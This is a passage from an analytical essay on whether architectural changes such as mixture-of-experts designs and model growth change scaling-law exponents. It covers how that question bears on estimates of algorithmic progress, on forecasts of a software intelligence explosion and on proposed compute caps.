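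Some of the additional growth comes from changing the design as compute increases. In their calculations, the best granularity rises from 8 at 3×10^18 FLOP to 64 at 5×10^25 FLOP, raising the number of experts from 512 to 4,096. Suppose that doubling the experts helped as much as 10% more compute at every scale, and that developers doubled them with each tenfold increase in compute. The multiplier would grow by 10% each time, even though no single design had a better exponent than the dense model. This growth is useful, but it lasts only while developers can keep adding experts. More experts mean more routing work and, if their size stays the same, more memory. In Clark and colleagues' fit for their best method, the gains also fell below a power law beyond roughly 300 experts.

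A better test of the exponent holds the expert design fixed. Tian, Chen and colleagues did this in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), using more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters. They fitted separate rules for dense models and mixtures to set the batch size, the learning rate and the split between model size and data. At equal compute, the best mixture was smaller than the best dense model and trained on more tokens, about 1.5 times as many at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 times at 10^22. A fixed token count would therefore have put the mixtures at a growing disadvantage as compute increased.

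Every mixture they tested had an advantage over the dense model that grew with compute, following a power law. The activation ratio, the share of experts that run for each token, had the most influence. With a ratio of 3.1% and a granularity of 12 (defined so that experts are half the size of Krajewski and colleagues' at the same granularity), their formula gives a multiplier of about 4.6 at 10^20 FLOP and just over 7 at 10^22. The multiplier therefore grows by about 26% with each tenfold increase in compute, with no change in the design. Their loss curves have no floor, which probably understates this growth, because the mixture is nearer the true floor and leaving the floor out flattens its curve more than the dense model's.

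To check the prediction, Tian and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and the mixture averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for the dense model. Since the dense model used about seven times the compute, the test confirms the size of the advantage at one budget, but it provides little evidence about the slope, which was estimated from runs between about 10^18 and 3×10^20 FLOP.

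The same company's earlier report, *Every FLOP Counts*, found a smaller advantage that grows more slowly with compute. The multiplier is about 3 at 10^21 FLOP and just over 3.5 at 10^24, so it grows by only about 5% per tenfold increase in compute. Lower sparsity could explain much of the difference in size, since Ling-Plus uses about 10% of its parameters for each token and the later test model uses about 5%. It explains the slower growth less easily, because Tian and colleagues' formula still gives growth of about 18% at an activation ratio of 10%. Tian and colleagues attribute the much larger multipliers of Krajewski and colleagues partly to a sparser design and partly to using the same training settings at every scale.

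Theory gives some reason to expect a gain mainly in the constant. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derives an upper bound on the error with three parts:

error ≲ N^(−2s/d) + N/n + R·log(eM/k)/n

Here N is the number of active parameters, n the number of training examples, s the smoothness of the function to be learned and d the dimension of the data. M is the number of experts, k the number that run for each token, and R grows with depth, text length and k. Apart from the last term, this is the bound for a dense network, with active parameters in place of total ones. Setting s = 2 gives Sharma and Kaplan's exponent of 4/d. M enters the bound only through a logarithm, and a larger M increases the amount of data required because there are more ways to route a text.

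However, improvement can be faster than an upper bound implies, and it was in the paper's own small experiments. With four experts active, going from 16 experts to 64 cut the loss from 2.73 to 2.37. Zoubeirou a Mayaki attributes this to experts specialising, which the bound ignores. Measurements are therefore needed to tell whether specialisation improves the exponent or only the constant. Those by Tian and colleagues, which span about two orders of magnitude of compute, suggest that it improves the exponent.

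### Adding depth during training

The most direct evidence that a change inside the transformer can alter the exponent comes from Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They divide a transformer's layers into an opening part, a core and a closing part, and test three changes:

- The boundary operator rescales each token's vector to a standard size before the core and before the closing part, and adds back the output of the opening part. It costs almost no compute.
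- Looping runs the core more than once with the same weights. An untied version gives each pass its own weights.
- Growth starts training with two passes through the core and switches to four between half and four-fifths of the way through. In the untied version, the new layers begin as copies of trained ones.

The boundary operator addresses a known weakness of deep transformers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and as the total grows, later layers change it proportionally less. Growing the model during training rests on the idea that networks learn simple patterns first, so a deep model wastes compute early on with layers it cannot yet use. Both kinds of waste could take up a larger share of compute in deeper models. Chen and colleagues made their models deeper as compute rose, so the gain from reducing this waste could grow with scale.

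They tuned each design separately. After setting the basic training options at a small size, they found each design's best number of tokens per parameter, its best time to grow and its own rule for lowering the learning rate as models got larger. They then trained models on up to about 10^20 FLOP. These are the compute multipliers over a standard transformer:

| Design | At 10^18 FLOP | At 10^20 FLOP |
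|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer with more layers | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator alone | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Operator and two untied passes | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Operator and untied growth | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The fitted exponent was 0.1113 for the standard transformer and 0.1168 for the grown one. The difference of 0.0055 is small, but Chen and colleagues put the standard error of each slope below 0.001. An error in the estimated loss floor is also unlikely to explain the difference. With a multiplier of 1.55, the two models' reducible losses differ by only about 5%, so a wrong floor would change both slopes by nearly the same proportion.

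Weight sharing affected only the constant. Two untied passes were 1.08 times as efficient as two looped ones at 10^18 FLOP and 1.06 times at 10^20. Among the grown models, untied versions were 1.16 and 1.14 times as efficient as looped ones at the same two scales. A looped model can therefore keep the exponent gain from growth without storing more parameters than a standard transformer, but it needs more compute than an untied grown model by a roughly fixed factor.

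Tuning could hide or exaggerate the effect. When Chen and colleagues gave the boundary-operator model the standard transformer's settings, its loss at the small size rose by 0.0078, and its advantage stayed constant instead of growing with size. Earlier studies that reused a baseline's settings may have missed exponent gains for this reason. When Chen and colleagues instead kept each design's small-model settings at every size, the looped and grown models looked better than they should have, because the standard transformer needed the steepest cut in learning rate as size increased.

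Another doubt is that the boundary operator might only have been compensating for standard models that became too deep as they scaled. Chen and colleagues kept width at 128 times the nominal depth, whereas Fahim and Karim's fit would have depth grow much more slowly than width. When Chen and colleagues held depth fixed and scaled only width, the operator's gain became constant. But adding layers to the standard transformer gave a steady gain of 1.08, which suggests that it was not too deep in this range. All the main runs also used the Muon optimizer, whose advantage over the older Adam shrank with scale when models grew in both width and depth, so the operator might help less with Adam.

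The evidence for their usable-depth explanation is mixed. They turned each layer's output into a prediction and found the layer after which these predictions stayed close to the model's final one. At 10^20 FLOP this was layer 20 in the deeper standard transformer, 24 in the untied two-pass model with the operator, and 36 in the grown model. But the boundary operator alone improved the exponent while barely changing this depth.

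To test the extrapolation, Chen and colleagues trained a grown model with 7.4 billion parameters on 1.23×10^21 FLOP, eight times the largest amount of compute in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 below the forecast. It also matched the estimated score of GPT-3 13B, a 2020 model, on 22 tasks while using about a twentieth of the compute, though the two models differed in training data and in many other ways.

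They did not train a standard transformer at that scale. Both the multiplier of 1.8 they report there and the 2.7 they project for 10^25 FLOP depend on the standard transformer's fitted curve. If the standard transformer's reducible loss were about 1 at that scale, a multiplier of 1.8 would correspond to a loss gap of about 0.07. An error of 0.03 in the curve's forecast would then change the multiplier considerably.

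These results contradict the claim that architecture never changes the exponent, at least between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP. It is less clear whether they contradict Liu and Gore's argument that exponents are universal. The finding on weight sharing agrees with Liu and Gore's prediction for looped transformers. The boundary operator fits less well, because in their formula, making each layer more useful would lower the coefficient of the depth term and so change only the constant. But Chen and colleagues' exponents of about 0.11 are well below the predicted 0.167, so Chen's models may still be in the earlier stage of training where Liu and Gore allow exponents to vary.

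Looping becomes more valuable when data is scarce. On fresh text, the best number of passes through the layers stayed between one and two at every compute budget. When Chen and colleagues instead trained for ten epochs on the same 100 million tokens, the best number rose from 1.4 to 6.7 as compute increased. In that setting, adding loops used 2.2 times less compute to match the best result from enlarging the model, probably because overfitting depends on how many parameters a model stores rather than how many layers it runs.

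## What the answer does to estimates of algorithmic progress and to forecasts

Forecasts of AI often summarise software progress with one figure, the factor by which the compute needed for a given performance falls each year. That figure depends only on the algorithms if better algorithms change just the constant. If they also change the exponent, the figure also depends on how quickly developers enlarge their training runs, and it would drop if developers stopped enlarging them.

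### Effective compute and the calendar

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who fitted a statistical model to results from hundreds of language models. They took the Chinchilla formula and replaced parameters N and training tokens D with effective quantities that grow with the calendar year:

L = E + P·(N·e^(nt))^(−α) + Q·(D·e^(dt))^(−β)

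Here t is the model's publication date in years, and n and d are rates estimated from the data. A model published one year later performs as if it had e^n times as many parameters and e^d times as much text. Effective compute is actual training compute times the compute multiplier from better algorithms. Because compute is proportional to N times D, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(n+d) a year even if actual compute stays the same.

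Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (uncertainty range roughly 2 to 22 months). This is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues quote a total gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, although a steady 2.8 times a year would reach that total in under ten years.

This form of the model keeps α and β fixed over time, so every improvement counts as a change in the constant. If a new architecture had made the curve steeper while training runs were growing, its widening advantage would have appeared in the fit as a faster yearly rate of progress.

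Forecasters adopted the same framing. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed algorithmic progress of about half an order of magnitude (roughly 3 times) a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described algorithmic advances as shifting the scaling curve and guessed in January 2025 that the shift was about 4 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Ho and others, used benchmark scores instead of loss and estimated about 6 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50 times across model families.

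Anson Ho reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI, a research group, in February 2026. Ho's best guess, which included post-training (the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions), was that efficiency grows by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. But Ho found such rates suspicious, because at 10 times a year DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and the two designs are not that different.

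### Rebuilding the total from separate improvements

Scale-dependent improvements could explain how a few changes produced such a large total. Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild the total by extending their measured curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, and combining the gains:

| Change | Compute multiplier in 2023 | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's split of compute | 352 | 72% |
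| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-independent changes | 2.6 | 12% |

The product of the multipliers is about 3,360. The first version of the paper had 6,930, and commentary from before the revision uses the older figures. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because multipliers combine by multiplication.

The result is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5 and corresponds to a gain of 2.1 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the gap. At 10^16 FLOP, the same reconstruction gives a gain of only about 20 times. They estimate that hardware improved 32-fold in ten years under Moore's law, so a group that trained only small models may have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

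### The same models at 63% a year and at zero

A scale-dependent gain also makes the yearly rate of progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The compute multiplier over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but they assume a constant multiplier of 2 over a dense transformer, which makes the rate of progress 0%.

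Their measured exponents roughly reproduce the 63%. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of 1.9 to 2.4 for each tenfold increase in compute, depending on whether that compute is the transformer's or the LSTM's. Training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so the advantage should grow by 48% to 73% a year even without new inventions.

The 63% is therefore a poor guide to how much less compute next year's model will need than this year's. It measures how quickly an old method falls behind as training runs grow. The 0% is less certain because it assumes a fixed multiplier for mixture-of-experts, which later work contradicts. If that multiplier grows by 26% per tenfold increase in compute, as Tian and colleagues' formula implies, the same models improve by about 15% a year relative to a dense transformer.

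### How well the reconstruction holds up

The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure extends their curve by about five orders of magnitude, which is why it is so sensitive to the exponent gap. The extrapolation can be partly checked at 2017 compute levels, where it puts the transformer's advantage at about 77 times. Ho and colleagues had estimated 60 times, and a University of Chicago team had estimated 20 to 50 times at around 10^19 FLOP. A large advantage by 2017 is therefore plausible, but these estimates cannot show whether it kept growing at the same rate for another three orders of magnitude of compute.

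The 22,000 is in doubt. Parker Whitfill (2025) pointed out that the statistical model treats all developers as having equally good algorithms at any given time. If small models get into the dataset only when they are unusually efficient, they would seem to do nearly as well as large ones, and the fit would underestimate the value of compute and overestimate algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues report that correcting for this bias might reduce estimated progress by about an order of magnitude. That would leave roughly 2,200, which is less than the 3,360 they reconstruct, so the rough agreement between the two totals is weak evidence for either. The bias could also run the other way.

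Better data is the main rival explanation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever training collection most resembled it. At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0 and better model recipes gave 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

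Multiplied together, they come to about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year, well below most of the estimates above. If gains depend on scale, we would expect slow progress at a small, fixed budget. The result is also consistent with the reconstruction's large figure for the transformer, because the oldest recipe, GPT-2's, was already a transformer.

Patel and Han doubt that the 12-to-3.7 split applies to large models. Much research on models went into keeping larger runs stable and affordable, which helps little at 10^19 FLOP. Careful data filtering also helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, another 2026 paper, reports that not filtering at all works best with enough compute. Some gains from data may therefore shrink as training runs grow, unlike the transformer's gains, which increase.

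### Returns to software research

The distinction between changing the exponent and changing only the constant matters most for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software speeds up their research, and progress accelerates while computing hardware stays roughly fixed. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether this feedback can overcome diminishing returns. The answer depends on the returns to software research, r, defined so that each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r.

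Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research they do each month. Doubling efficiency again requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but research now accumulates twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. For example, an r of 2 gives a factor of 0.71, and an r of 0.5 gives a factor of 2.

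Researchers estimate r from history by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. If part of the measured efficiency gain came from larger training runs, the numerator is too high for an explosion on fixed hardware, where training runs could not grow much.

Tillman, in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), estimates how large this effect might be, using figures from before Gundlach and colleagues' revision. Tillman finds that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 when compute grew as it did historically, and about every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. If research inputs had doubled once a year, r would be 1.7 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Almost all of the efficiency gain at 10^18 FLOP came from replacing the LSTM,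 and without that change the doubling time would be far longer than 13 months.

Ho thinks estimates of r err in both directions. Many assumed that efficiency triples each year. If it actually grows tenfold, r roughly doubles. But in the models behind these estimates, software progress comes from research effort, sometimes combined with compute for experiments. Ho knows of none that include larger training runs as a source. Ho now considers an explosion less likely than before, but still possible. Automated researchers might find many scale-independent improvements, or designs whose advantage grows so steeply with scale that existing budgets are enough. They might also make progress through better data, where the evidence for scale-dependence is weaker. Ho doubts the first two routes because human researchers would probably have found such improvements already if they were easy to find.

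Compute may limit the discovery of algorithmic advances as well as their use. The Chicago team concluded in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest historical advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Ho cites a similar observation by Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. An automated laboratory could therefore run many small experiments and still choose the wrong designs.

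### Why scale-dependence can cut either way

Tillman accepts that slower past progress at fixed compute is a reason to expect slower progress in an explosion, but argues that the past is a weaker guide if each level of compute makes different improvements available. An explosion that began with training runs of 10^32 FLOP might find many algorithms that don't help at 10^27. This possibility makes forecasts less certain in both directions, but it isn't by itself a reason to think the new improvements would be better than the old ones. Tillman's optimism on that point is based on analogies, such as the abilities humans gained from what is largely a scaled-up primate brain.

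One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, assuming that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. After five years at that rate, a run at the cap would be as capable as a 2.4×10^26 FLOP run today. If the yearly factor were 1.9, which corresponds to a 13-month doubling time, it would match a run of only about 2.5×10^25 FLOP. The right rate for runs near the cap is unknown, since the 13-month figure applies to 10^18 FLOP, but a cap should stay effective for longer if many gains appear only in runs above it. There would also be less need to restrict research, which the proposal acknowledges is controversial.

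If algorithmic gains grow with scale, it looks harder to hold back algorithms while letting training runs grow. As compute rises, a scale-dependent improvement becomes easier to notice, and even a clumsy implementation can beat a well-tuned baseline. Tillman imagines a world that had missed the transformer until 2026. By then, a badly built transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but researchers would still be unlikely to overlook it.

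### Measuring from last year's algorithms

How much scale-dependence inflates r depends on how companies measure progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that it inflates r but expects the effect to be small. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3×10^25. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10^26 FLOP, so the usual calculation gives a gain of 3.3 times. To imitate fixed hardware, the company should instead train a model with the 2026 algorithms and the 2025 budget. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5 times.

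Because r depends on the logarithm of the gain, the correction lowers r by about 24%. An estimate of 1.4 would fall to about 1.07, still above the threshold, but an estimate of 1.2 would fall to about 0.91, below it. The correction is modest because the baseline is only a year old, so only one year's growth in compute can inflate the gain. When today's models are compared with LSTMs, more than a decade of growth can inflate it.

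The invented numbers may overstate the problem. In them, the newer algorithms' advantage grows about 1.8-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, close to what Gundlach and colleagues measured between LSTMs and transformers. If it grew by 26%, as Tian and colleagues' formula implies for mixtures of experts, the correction would lower r by only about 9%. However, retraining at the old budget tests only algorithms already found. If researchers found some of them only because larger runs made the benefit visible, research on fixed hardware would slow by more than the correction accounts for.

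METR, an independent evaluator, reported in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, probably because AI was helping with the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that training compute had not begun to grow any faster. The speedup therefore counts against the view that extra research labour achieves little unless compute growth accelerates too. But training compute was still growing, so the speedup doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

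### The loss records of 2026

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining loss of successive models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and scaling laws usually describe the loss from this stage. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, hoping that developers would use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code that OpenAI had written and kept out of training. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model.

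*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to loss against release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. With a fixed scaling law and steady growth in compute, the fall should have slowed, because the reducible loss would shrink by the same percentage each year and so by a smaller amount. Either compute grew faster, the constant improved faster, or the exponent improved.

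The record plots loss against time, so it cannot show whether the exponent or the constant changed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Even that plot could not separate the two. Each model has its own architecture, data and settings, so it supplies only one point on its own scaling curve, which is not enough to determine the curve's slope.

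Because the floor is unknown, even the growth in effective compute is hard to estimate. Suppose the loss falls from 0.90 to 0.744 in a year and the exponent is 0.15. Effective compute then grew by a factor of 3.6 if the floor is zero, and by a factor of 27 if the floor is 0.5. Both figures combine the effects of larger training runs and better algorithms.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes the sudden change to OpenAI solving a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years, then applying two years of accumulated research to a large stock of unused compute. A one-off catch-up like this would produce the same bend without changing the exponent. Part of the bend could also come from the measurement, because the figures may not correct for a new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).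 A tokenizer that puts more text into each token raises the loss per token, which could hide some of the earlier progress. The post argues that the acceleration is probably not an artefact, but notes that the test set was small.

Anthropic's record has the same limitation. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published it in December, also as loss over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also stresses that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems by rewarding good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. Tillman thinks the gains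 from reinforcement learning probably depend strongly on scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before rewards can teach it anything, but knows of no study that measures reinforcement learning's compute multiplier at different scales.
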